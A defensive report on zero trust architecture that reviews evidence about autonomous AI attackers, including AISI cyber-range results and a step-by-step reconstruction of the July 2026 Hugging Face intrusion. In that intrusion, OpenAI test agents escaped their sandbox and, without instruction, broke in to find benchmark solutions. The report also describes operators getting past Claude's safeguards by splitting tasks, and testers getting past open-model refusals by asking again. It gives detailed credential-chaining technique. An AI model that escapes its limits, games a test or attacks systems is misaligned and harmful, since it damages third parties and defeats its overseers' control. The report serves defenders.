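# AI Attackers and Zero Trust: Finding and Removing Exploitable Trust in Enterprise Networks

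## What zero trust requires and where trust remains

Zero trust is a way of designing computer networks so that every request for a resource, such as a file, database, printer or running service, must pass a check. The check covers who is asking and whether they are allowed access, whatever network the request comes from. John Kindervag coined the name while at the research firm Forrester, but the idea is older. The US Defense Department had worked on securing individual transactions under the label "black core", and in 2004 the Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security officers, publicised the case against relying on defences at a network's edge.

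The standard account is still *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued as Special Publication 800-207. *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues, 2025) describes 19 example networks that NIST and 24 collaborators built on the 2020 principles. According to *Lightweight Zero Trust via Automotive SDN* (2026), the later US guides refine the 2020 tenets but leave the underlying model unchanged.

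### From the perimeter to the single request

The older design puts firewalls between the company's network and the internet and treats everything inside as trusted. An employee who logs in once can then reach many systems, and so can an intruder who takes over one machine inside the network. Security engineers call an intruder's spread from one compromised system to others in the same network lateral movement, and Rose and colleagues count it among the biggest challenges for US federal agencies. The firewalls also don't protect staff at home or services in a commercial cloud, which are outside the company's network.

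Access of this kind rests on implicit trust. The network grants access because of location, past approval or association, without a check at the time of the request. Google gave the best-known early demonstration that a large company could work without implicit trust. In *BeyondCorp*, Ward (2014) announced that Google was giving up its privileged internal network and moving its corporate applications to the internet. Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues explain in a later paper in the series that access under the new scheme depends on the device, its state and its user, and that Google treats its own network as no safer than any other.

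Rose and colleagues use an airport to show what remains after a checkpoint. Passengers pass security once and then mill about the boarding area with staff and crew, and everyone there has the same standing because everyone went through the same gate. The boarding area is an implicit trust zone. Zero trust moves the gate as close as possible to each aircraft door, so that the zone behind it shrinks. The seven tenets of SP 800-207 spell out what that takes. In plain words:

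1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource. A personal phone may count as one too, if it can reach company systems.
2. All communication needs protection, wherever it runs. A request from a desk at headquarters has to meet the same requirements as one from a café.
3. Approval covers one resource for one session, with the least privilege the task needs. Getting into one resource does not open another.
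4. The decision follows a policy that takes in the identity of the requester, the application and the state of the device, and perhaps also behaviour, time and place.
5. The company monitors the condition of every device it owns or admits, and may refuse all connections from one that is unpatched or subverted.
6. Checks come before access and recur during it, for instance after a set time or when someone's behaviour looks odd.
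7. The company gathers as much information as it can about devices, traffic and requests, and uses it to improve the policy.

Rose and colleagues call these tenets an ideal that few networks will meet in pure form. The wording also leaves room for implicit trust. They define zero trust in terms of decisions per request, but their third tenet refers to sessions and allows that the check may have happened only "sometime recently". A session can carry hundreds of requests, and whatever happens between two checks relies on a past approval, which is implicit trust on a smaller scale.

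### One payroll request, step by step

Three components control access to resources. The policy engine decides whether to allow a request, and the policy administrator carries out the decision by opening or closing the path to the resource. The engine and administrator together form the policy decision point. The third component, the policy enforcement point, lets the traffic through or blocks it. These components communicate over a control plane, a channel that ordinary users and applications cannot reach directly.

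Suppose a payroll employee, working from home on a company laptop, opens a colleague's payroll record. SP 800-207 contains a similar but shorter walk-through, in which a laptop user connects to a human resources database.

The employee first logs in by typing a password and touching a security key, a small device that answers a cryptographic challenge. These are credentials, which a principal presents to prove its identity or authority. A principal is anything that can have an identity and receive access, such as a person, a device, a service or an AI agent. The identity provider, the system that verifies principals' identities for all the others, checks the credentials against its records. This check is called authentication, and it establishes who is asking but not whether they may access payroll.

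The identity provider then issues a token, a short statement that names the employee, the application it is for and the time it expires. The provider signs the token with a private key, and other systems check the signature with the matching public key. The payroll application never receives the password. It accepts the employee because the signature is valid, so the company relies on the identity provider's records and login checks, and on nobody else having the signing key. An intruder with a copy of the key could forge tokens without logging in.

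Anyone who steals a bearer token can use it. A sender-constrained token works only together with a private key held by its rightful user, and that key is harder to steal than the token. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo complain in *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post on identity for AI agents, that people often leave tokens and keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

The laptop also has to identify itself, since the employee's credentials prove nothing about the machine. It presents a certificate that the company installed, and a program on it reports the operating system version, missing patches and installed software. Because this report comes from the laptop itself, an intruder who controls the operating system may be able to make a compromised laptop appear secure.

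The next step is authorisation, the decision whether this principal may perform this action on this resource at this moment. The program on the laptop forwards the request to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine. The engine checks it against the list of employees and their roles, the inventory of devices, the payroll system's requirements, reports of current attacks and the record of past activity. Some engines approve a request only if it meets every criterion, while others compare a weighted score with a threshold.

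Either way, the policy engine's decision is only as good as its data. If the employee moved to marketing in March and nobody updated the role, the engine will correctly apply its rules and approve the request. So the company trusts whoever maintains the roles and whoever can edit the rules. It also trusts that the engine's information is current. According to *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026), a paper on drones and other devices that switch between radio networks, SP 800-207 implicitly assumes that the policy engine can always see the signals it uses to make decisions. That assumption fails each time a drone changes networks. It fails less often for an office laptop, but the laptop's last health report can still be hours out of date.

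If the engine approves, the policy administrator sets up an encrypted connection between the laptop and a gateway in front of the payroll application, and may issue a key for that session. The gateway and the program on the laptop together form the enforcement point. The session ends when the work is done, time runs out or the employee fails a repeated check. This procedure works only if the gateway carries out its instructions and no other route to the payroll system, such as a forgotten maintenance connection, bypasses the gateway.

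Behind the gateway, the payroll application fetches the record from a salary database using a service account, an identity used by software rather than a person. In a common arrangement, the database receives only the service account's identity, not the employee's. That account can read every record because the application serves the whole department, so the database trusts the application to request the right record for the right person. An application in this position could become a confused deputy, a program that someone induces to use its own authority for a person who lacks it.

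SP 800-207 permits an even larger zone. In its enclave model, several small services, such as database lookup and salary disbursement, together run one business process behind a single gateway. Rose and colleagues concede that the gateway may be unable to protect each service individually. The model suits old systems that cannot have their own gateways, including payroll systems in many companies.

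Finally, the policy engine logs its decision, and other systems log the connection and the query. Investigators will later rely on these logs being complete and unaltered by intruders.

Suppose an auditor at an outside accounting firm needs to see the same record. The employer could create an account for the auditor, but such accounts accumulate and stay active after they are needed. Under federation, the employer's systems instead accept a login authenticated by the accounting firm's identity provider. The employer still decides what the auditor may open, but it relies on the accounting firm to verify that the person logging in is the auditor.

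The table shows how far a failure at each of these points can reach. Everything an intruder can reach from a single compromised principal is usually called its blast radius.

| What the request relies on | Where it enters | Reach if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Identity provider's records and login checks | Login | One account if one check fails; every account if an intruder controls the provider |
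| Signing key | Token | Any user, in every application that accepts the key |
| Device report | Device check | Whatever the user of that laptop may open |
| Policy data, and those who edit it | Decision | From one outdated role to everything the policy governs |
| Gateway as the only way in | Session | The resources behind that gateway |
| Calling service | Database query | Every record the service account can read |
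| Partner's identity provider | Federated login | Everything open to the partner's staff |
| Logs | Afterwards | No access as such, but an intrusion that nobody notices |

Zero trust improves on the perimeter because an intruder on a marketing employee's laptop can no longer even connect to the salary database. Ordinary machines and accounts now receive only narrow trust, but some of the trust has moved to the identity provider, its signing key and the policy decision point. Every request depends on these, and a failure in them affects more of the network than the loss of any laptop. Rose and colleagues claim less than the term "zero trust" implies. They define it as a set of ideas for minimising uncertainty in access decisions, and they add that the uncertainties "cannot be eliminated".

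### The threats that SP 800-207 lists

The same document names seven threats to a network built on its own principles. The first is subversion of the decision process. An administrator who can configure the policy engine can make unapproved changes or mistakes, and a compromised policy administrator could give a device access to resources it should not have. Rose and colleagues recommend configuring and monitoring these components carefully, and logging and auditing every change.

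An attacker who has both the credentials and the company laptop of a human resources employee may still get into the employee database under zero trust, because the request looks valid in every respect. But intruders now have to target people who already have access to what they want. A policy engine that uses recent history may help. It can raise an alert when someone who normally opens 20 to 30 records a day suddenly opens more than 100, which an engine that evaluates each request alone would miss. A check on volume would not catch an intruder who opens only 25 a day.

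Rose and colleagues also write that zero trust "prevents any compromised accounts or assets from moving laterally", which is too strong. The claim holds where permissions are narrow and no route bypasses the gateway. In their appendix, they use the weaker phrase "minimize or prevent".

Much of the traffic on the network is encrypted, so defenders may have to infer an attack from addresses and timing. The stored traffic records and the tool that holds the access policies are also valuable targets. The policies show which accounts can open which resources, which helps an attacker choose whose credentials to go after.

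Another two concern availability. If an attack or a cloud provider's error takes down the policy administrator or the enforcement points, nothing can connect and work stops. And a company whose components exchange data in one vendor's proprietary format may take so long to leave that vendor after a security failure that the delay does serious harm.

The seventh threat, which concerns the software agents that manage security, is now the most topical. In 2020 companies were already using AI and other software agents for this work, sometimes in place of a human administrator. Rose and colleagues noted that such an agent might need only an API key (a fixed secret string that a program presents) where a human would need several proofs of identity. An attacker could steal the agent's credentials, or trick the agent into granting access or performing a task on the attacker's behalf. They called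 the question of how these agents should authenticate themselves "an open issue". It was still open in February 2026, when Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked the public what strong authentication for an AI agent would consist of.

This list is expert judgement, informed by a survey of vendors and drawn up when there were few mature deployments to learn from. The appendix to SP 800-207 lists, among other gaps in knowledge, what a successful compromise of a zero trust network would look like. But it predicts that attackers would start phishing the extra login factors and look for business processes still running on the old perimeter model. The second prediction is especially important because Rose and colleagues expect most companies to run a mixture of old and new indefinitely. In such a mixture, an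 attacker could bypass the payroll gateway by taking last month's payroll export from a file server that still trusts the office network.

### The two positions of an autonomous attacker

An autonomous attacker is an AI system that plans and carries out an intrusion with little or no human direction. It can operate from one of two positions, and the payroll example looks quite different from each.

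The outside attacker starts with no valid identity. It has to steal a credential, take over a device or find a flaw in something exposed to the internet, and then pass a new check for each further resource. Every step of the payroll request, beginning with the login, is an obstacle for this attacker. Google Cloud, which sells defences against such attacks, reports that over the past year adversaries went from experimenting with AI to deploying autonomous agents.

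The inside attacker is an AI agent that the company itself deployed. It has credentials and runs on an approved machine, and the gateway grants it access as intended. It can become an attacker if an outsider hijacks it, for instance by planting instructions in a document it will read, which makes it a confused deputy working for that outsider. It can also exceed its task with no outsider involved. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that even an agent with strictly limited authorisation may, in pursuit of its goal, exploit vulnerabilities or pick up orphaned credentials, which still work although nobody manages them. NIST's (2026) discussion paper on its planned cybersecurity profile for AI likewise lists goal hijack separately from privilege misuse and unintended tool use.

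Google now considers BeyondCorp inadequate against this second attacker. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) says the 2014 design assumed that requesters are human and act at human speed, and that the application is the right place for the trust boundary. It also points to "ambient authority", where an agent receives all of its user's permissions, often far more than its task needs. In the paper's hypothetical example, a sales agent with permission to read sales reports tries to open a highly confidential strategy document. The older check allows the request because the agent and the employee who prompted it both have valid certificates and permission to read sales reports.

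The scenario shows a weakness in coarse implementations of zero trust more than in the tenets themselves. SP 800-207 already called for access rules to be as granular as possible, and a rule for the document instead of the application would have stopped the agent. Valente and Zalewski want each action checked, partly by an AI system that judges whether the action fits the person's assigned work. That system would need broad access to the company's personnel records, project assignments and activity logs, and it would belong in the table above because it must also be trusted.

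Stronger login checks and theft-resistant tokens make an outside attacker's work harder, but they do little against a deployed agent, which logs in with its own valid credentials. The authorisation decision can stop the agent, as can monitoring that detects when a permitted request makes no sense. The two positions can also combine, because an outside attacker that cannot get past the payroll login may find it easier to email instructions to an agent that already has access.

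## What AI attackers can do inside a company network

The best measurements of autonomous attackers come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models before and after release. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks, and gives a model a goal to reach inside them. The model has to plan the attack, link many steps and recover when one fails, without human help.

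In 2025 researchers were still asking whether a language model could hack a company network from the inside. Andreas Happe and Jürgen Cito tested this in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* on a deliberately weak practice network running Active Directory, the Microsoft software that many companies use to store accounts and check logins. It was an assumed-breach test, meaning that the attacker started with a foothold inside the network. Their program took over accounts on its own, searched ordinary files for passwords and repaired its own faulty commands. But it also spent long stretches on dead ends, and it lost information between the part that planned and the part that carried out the plan.

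### The Last Ones

AISI's first widely reported range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on about 20 machines, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. Its defences are weak, and its designers planted a route for the attacker to find. They estimate that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish the attack.

No model had finished it before April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that providers count to measure a model's use. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit, so it would probably have got further with a larger budget.

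AISI concluded from this only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had gained access to them. The range had no active defenders, few defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say how the model would do against a well-defended company. Mythos Preview failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates a site with industrial control equipment. It got stuck on the office systems and never reached the industrial ones.

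About a month after that failure, a newer version of the model solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to the institute's May update, quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

### Zero Energy

AISI then built a range meant to last, called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It took five months to build, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design. No one planted an attack path in the network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as finding out whether a model can discover one by itself in a network that experts have already reviewed for weaknesses.

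The range has separate Active Directory installations for corporate, management and research systems. It also has single sign-on, endpoint protection (software on each machine that blocks suspicious activity), signed or encrypted internal traffic and a dedicated workstation for administrators. A zero trust network would have most of these too. The models started on a machine with network access but no login credentials, and their goal was to gain administrator control of the research systems.

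*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that the two newest OpenAI models tested solved the Zero Energy cyber range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the times and costs from AISI's technical report.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
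| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

In these runs, the models' safeguards were switched off, no defenders responded, the network had no cloud systems or real users, and the models had an accidental head start inside it. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an infrastructure fault. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the institute accepts that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

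Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence that the model usually succeeds on this network. If its true success rate there were 78%, it would have only a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. But the runs all used the same range, so they are a sample of one for judging how the model would do on other companies' networks, and more runs on that range would not change this.

How the models got in may matter more than their score. They attacked the hardened services by forming hypotheses, testing them with experiments, and building or repairing their own tools. Zorz says AISI had not seen this in any earlier range. An attacker like this may therefore get into a product even after a defender has fixed every known vulnerability in it.

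### What the limits do to the result

AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking, so its results show what the models can do without them. A member of the public would get much less help. Thesis9 notes that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on high-risk security work and extra vetting for customers who want wider access. These measures work only while the developer controls the model and nobody finds a way around the safeguards.

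For defenders, the test's most important limitation is that it had no security team. Endpoint protection ran automatically, but no person or AI system investigated alerts, cut off accounts or isolated machines. The test gives no evidence about whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do serious damage in a live network. Fifteen hours is long enough for an attentive security team to step in, if something raises an alarm. The models also had little reason to avoid attention, so the noise they made in the range is a poor guide to how they would behave in a network that a company was monitoring.

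A mistake in the range's router gave the models this head start. It let them make connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into an outward-facing machine. They still had no credentials and had to defeat those services. In effect, AISI accidentally ran an assumed-breach test. The result is good evidence about lateral movement but weak evidence about getting in from the internet. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

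The mistake is also a small example of implicit trust. If a gateway had authenticated every connection, a false internal address would have been much less useful, and the models would have had to attack the gateway or steal a credential first.

Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks, and everything in it runs on the company's own premises. The institute, quoted by Zorz, calls this unusual today because most organisations rely on cloud identity providers and managed services. A real company is easier to attack in that it has staff to deceive and forgotten servers to exploit, but harder in that the attacker has far more to search. The test also didn't cover cloud identity providers, which matters particularly to readers with a zero trust network because its whole design depends on that component.

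Three other choices made the task easier. AISI turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that shields stored login secrets, because it did not work well on the simulated hardware. The systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The model also only had to gain administrator control, not find the valuable research, copy it out or hide its tracks.

Thesis9 quotes the institute as calling the findings "a floor, not a ceiling". The models had no internet access, so they could not look anything up or download a tool. Larger budgets, better supporting software or a person steering the model could all improve the results. A range that a model solves every time also cannot show how much harder a network would have to be to stop it. The result is therefore a floor for what the models can do in an unattended network with their safeguards off, but their success rate against a company that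 monitors and responds could be well below 100%.

AISI says the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability. Under OpenAI's framework, a model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy is relevant to the second criterion.

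Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports more modest results on something closer to the first. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, set GPT-6 Astra challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. The model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at the easy, medium and hard levels and discovered several previously unknown flaws in widely used software. But most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any at the highest level. The two findings are consistent, because an intruder in a network can attack the weakest of many components, while a challenge on a single product doesn't offer that choice.

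### Attacks outside the laboratory

In November 2025, Anthropic described a real attack campaign run largely by AI. Two months earlier, it had detected a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state using its programming agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations around the world. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. The operators got past the model's safeguards by splitting the attack into harmless-looking tasks and pretending to be a security firm doing authorised tests.

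The group tried thirty organisations and broke into only a few. Claude sometimes claimed to have credentials that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. These are failures of a 2025 model, and the account comes from Claude's developer. It is still useful evidence that attackers can succeed by trying many organisations and failing at most of them, which can't be seen in the ranges because each contains only one company.

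Later cases suggest that AI attackers still rely heavily on simple weaknesses. Martin (2026) writes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. The intrusion at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, also happened that July.

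AI also makes it harder to tell a dangerous attacker from a minor one. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compares a year of Anthropic's investigations with a standard catalogue of attack techniques. The resulting patterns cast doubt on judging attackers by their technical sophistication or the range of techniques they use, which makes sense if an AI model can supply both.

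Despite these cases, nobody has yet reported a wave of attacks to match the test results. In the same September article, Martin wrote that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that a comparable rise in cyberattacks "has not yet been observed". That sentence is Martin's own, though others have attributed it to the NCSC. In November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still seen no corresponding increase in exploitation. The NCSC's head, Richard Horne, nevertheless warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents within months. His reason was that AI can now find and exploit, at great scale, weaknesses that companies have tolerated for years.

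NCSC gave a stronger warning in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published on the same day as the Zero Energy test results. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency now thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those below its baseline standards. The agency expects that defenders could detect such attacks, and it warns against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. It also thinks any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date.

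The familiar advice is that companies should take systems off the internet where they can, patch the rest within hours, retire what they cannot patch or monitor, and use passkeys, a login method that resists phishing. The NCSC also suggests moving many internet-facing systems behind identity management. This leaves fewer systems that attackers can reach directly from the internet, but makes security depend more on the identity provider.

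The December warning concerns what the models can do, while the autumn observations concern what criminals and states have visibly done with them, so both can be true. Several things could explain the gap. Safeguards and vetting restrict use of the strongest models, many criminals earn enough with older methods, and a victim may not recognise that an AI system did the work. Both the warning and the observations predate the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. A company that waits for attack statistics to rise before it redesigns its network will probably be late, because the redesign takes longer than the models have recently taken to improve.

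### How soon the same ability spreads

OpenAI and Anthropic can apply safeguards and vetting because they run their models on their own computers. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, run the model privately and remove its training to refuse harmful requests. The developer cannot monitor how it is used or withdraw it.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test a single skill. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The 7-month figure comes from the ranges, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. On The Last Ones, it matched Opus 4.6 up to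 step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has few ranges and because a stall may reflect either missing hacking skill or an inability to carry out a long plan.

Safeguards did little to stop the models. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open-weight model in the study, refused a few tasks, but the testers got past these refusals by asking again. A full 100-million-token run on a range cost only about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which made less progress than the others.

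If the lag holds, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released in mid-November 2026, would arrive between March and June 2027. The NCSC also expects comparable capability in open models during 2027, according to KBY Technologies. Such a model could arrive later, because the Astra models came after the large jumps that began with Mythos Preview, and AISI says its figures do not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. It could also arrive slightly earlier, because the testers made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so the true gap may have been slightly smaller than they measured.

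### Why breadth matters

An intruder needs only one route that works. Suppose that each possible route through a network, such as an old service account or an unpatched server, works 5% of the time. One try fails with probability 0.95, and *n* independent tries all fail with probability 0.95 to the power *n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is 14% for three tries and 87% for forty. A human intruder short of time might pick the three most promising routes. An AI system can go through all forty, and routes that were too unlikely to be worth a person's afternoon become part of the real risk.

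The 87% figure assumes the routes are independent, but routes into the same network seldom are. They run on the same software with the same patches, the same team configured them, and many rely on one identity provider. Suppose nine networks in ten are so well maintained that none of the forty routes works, while in the tenth each route works half the time. The average is still 5% per route, but an attacker who picks a network at random succeeds only 9% of the time with three tries and 10% with forty, because more tries don't help against a network where no route works.

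The Zero Energy results look more like this second case. Every completed run by the two Astra models succeeded and every run by GPT-5.6 Sol failed, so each model either could solve the range or could not. The Last Ones fell in between, with Mythos Preview succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. If that reflects a steady 30% chance per run, an attacker who ran it three times would have had a 66% chance of at least one success.

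Dependence between routes can also hurt the defender. Forty routes that each have a 5% chance of working give two working routes on average, however dependent they are. But the weak network in the example has about twenty working routes, so closing one or two would achieve very little. It is more useful to look for a shared cause, such as a password that several service accounts use.

Detection also lowers the intruder's chance of success. Suppose each failed try on the forty independent routes carries a 10% chance that the defenders notice and throw the intruder out for good. If the intruder tries the routes one after another, its overall chance of success falls from 87% to 34%. Even fairly poor detection therefore helps a lot, and Zero Energy left it out. The benefit disappears if the intruder can make all forty tries before anyone reacts, so a fast response matters as much as detection.

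### Planning assumptions

Defenders need design figures based on this evidence. The figures below come from a small network without defenders, so they are planning values, not forecasts for any one company.

Defenders should assume that an intruder with a foothold can gain administrator control in about five hours, though fifteen is more typical. An intruder who starts at 6 p.m. could have control before midnight, or by about 9:30 the next morning at the median pace. Monitoring that depends on office hours would miss most of the intrusion. These times will probably shorten. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber capability was doubling every eight months, cut the figure to 4.7 months in February 2026, and then saw new models exceed that pace.

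Defenders should assume that the intruder will find and try every weakness it can reach, including those a human would skip, so they can no longer accept a risk on the grounds that nobody would bother to exploit it. They should also assume that one of these attempts will give the intruder a foothold, whether through a stolen credential, a flaw in an exposed service or a mistake like the one in AISI's router, and ask what it could reach from there.

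AI attackers' ability to persist is partly proven. GPT-6 Astra kept working towards one goal for a median of 42.6 hours, so it is reasonable to plan for attacks that last days without a break and for a fresh attempt after each failure. That result does not show that a model can sustain a campaign for months. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a paper from March 2026, treats AI systems able to automate such campaigns as a possibility within years. Nobody has tested on a range whether a model can remain hidden in a company that is looking for it.

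Attacks cost too little for the expense to protect anyone whose data is worth stealing. At $168 a run, attacking a hundred companies would cost $16,800. Even if only 5% of those attempts succeeded, each success would cost about $3,360, which is little compared with what a ransomware gang can demand. For now, the difficulty of getting access to the strongest models without their safeguards holds such attacks back, but defenders should assume that access will get easier during 2027.

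## What the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 relied on

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. It is the best-documented intrusion by AI agents, because both Hugging Face and OpenAI, which ran the agents, have published reconstructions. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. Its technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July, and OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August.

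### Who ran the agents

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing them on ExploitGym. This set of tasks measures whether a model can find a software vulnerability and turn it into a working attack. OpenAI runs the test without its production safeguards because it wants to know what a model can do before deciding which safeguards to add.

Two models took part. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved AISI's Zero Energy range. The other was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, and it carried out most of the intrusion. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

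The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, because they inferred that it might host the solutions to their test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves were from that unsolved group. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

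The agents escaped their test environment through a previously unknown flaw in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They then attacked Hugging Face from someone else's application on Modal, a cloud service.

### From one dataset to several clusters

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens that had ended up in a public dataset, and shared them with the other agents. These were bearer tokens, so the platform accepted them from anyone.

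Hugging Face's site shows previews of datasets, so a user who can publish a dataset can also get the company's servers to open it. Early on Saturday 11 July, an agent published a dataset whose configuration pointed to files on the processing server. The server read them and returned the contents, including its passwords and keys. This made it a confused deputy, because it used its own access to read files for an uploader who had no access to them. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) notes that a filter on web addresses had blocked the agents' earlier attempts but did not apply to local files. Later that day, the agents used a second flaw in the same software to run their own code on the server.

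After that, they rarely needed another software flaw. Hugging Face uses Kubernetes, which runs programs in separate containers across a group of machines called a cluster. Its cloud provider's metadata service gives programs on a machine that machine's credentials. An agent inside a container asked for these credentials and received them. It then contacted the cluster's control software as if it were the machine and requested tokens for a storage service. The tokens were valid for 24 hours.

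The storage service had permission to start containers anywhere in the cluster. The agents used this to start one with access to the whole underlying machine, and they spread to eleven machines. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) gives the times of the next steps, all on Saturday evening (UTC):

- **19:53:** The agents had unrestricted control of a machine.
- **20:23:** They read one stored object that contained 136 keys.
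- **21:23:** They used one of those keys to join the company's virtual private network (VPN).
- **22:43:** They used another to reach a connector with administrator rights across the internal clusters.

OpenAI and Hugging Face give different times for how long the agents took to reach the connector. OpenAI says they ran their first command on a server at 16:07 and used the connector around midnight, about eight hours later. In Hugging Face's timeline, as Delinea gives it, they were running commands at 10:10 and reached the connector twelve and a half hours later. Both figures lie between the fastest run on Zero Energy and GPT-6.2 Astra's median there, although the two networks differ too much for a strict comparison.

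The table shows the trust relation behind each step. The last column draws on Hugging Face's repairs, Delinea's analysis, and trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*.

| Stage | Trust relation used | Why the system honoured it | What would have refused or narrowed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the dataset | The platform trusts whoever holds a user token | The tokens were valid and worked for any holder | Revoking exposed tokens; sender-constrained tokens |
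| Opening the dataset | The server trusts an uploaded configuration | The filter covered web addresses, not local files | Processing uploads in isolation, with no secrets within reach |
| Cloud credentials | The metadata service trusts programs on the machine | The request came from the right machine | Blocking containers from the metadata service |
| Tokens for the storage service | The cluster trusts a machine to request tokens for services | The agent had the machine's real credentials and used a documented function | Limits on which tokens a machine may request, and for how long |
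| Control of machines | The cluster trusts the storage service to start containers | Its role allowed this everywhere, and no rule rejected containers with full access | A narrower role, and a rule against such containers |
| The 136 keys | The secret store trusts any account with read permission | The agents controlled such an account | Separate secrets with separate permissions |
| Company VPN | The VPN trusts any device with an enrolment key | The key was valid and worked repeatedly | Single-use keys for known devices |
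| Other clusters | Every cluster trusts the same connector | A setup error had given its one credential full administrator rights | One credential per cluster, with only the rights it needs |
| Forged identities | Services trust any token signed with the company's key | The signatures were genuine | A signing service that checks each request and never releases the key |
| Source code | The repositories trust an approved integration | It had real permission to write | Rules protecting build scripts, which held |

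Delinea, an identity security company, says the agents never had to defeat an authentication control. That is broadly right for everything after the entry. The checks identified each credential correctly, but the rules then allowed it too much. The metadata service is the clearest case of implicit trust because it issued credentials based on location alone. The VPN was nearly as bad because its key was labeled for automated build work, which let every device that joined with it reach the internal build systems. The agents enrolled devices 181 times.

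Authorisation limits also blocked some of the agents' attempts. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent obtained a machine's credentials and tried to read the cluster's secrets with them, but the cluster denied the request because the credentials covered only that machine. The prototype's agents got past the same limit by requesting another service's tokens. Later, the agents used their write permission to propose a change to a private code repository. According to OpenAI, this triggered an automated build that made a network connection. But Hugging Face's rules prevented malicious edits to the build scripts, and nobody merged the change.

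Each control in the last column would have blocked or limited a step that the agents took, but perhaps not the whole intrusion. Delinea considers the metadata service the most valuable place to break the attack chain. But by the time the agents reached it, they already had a static database password from the first file they read and were trying many routes in parallel, so they might have found another route if one had been closed. Narrower roles, fewer stored keys, and separate services with their own identities would have helped against several routes at once.

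The accounts disagree about what the agents accessed with the stolen signing key. Delinea reports that Hugging Face saw forged tokens used to read only the agents' own private datasets. OpenAI later reported that the agents used a forged token to download a 731-megabyte private file of test material from a user's account. OpenAI had the agents' own records, so its account of this step is probably more complete.

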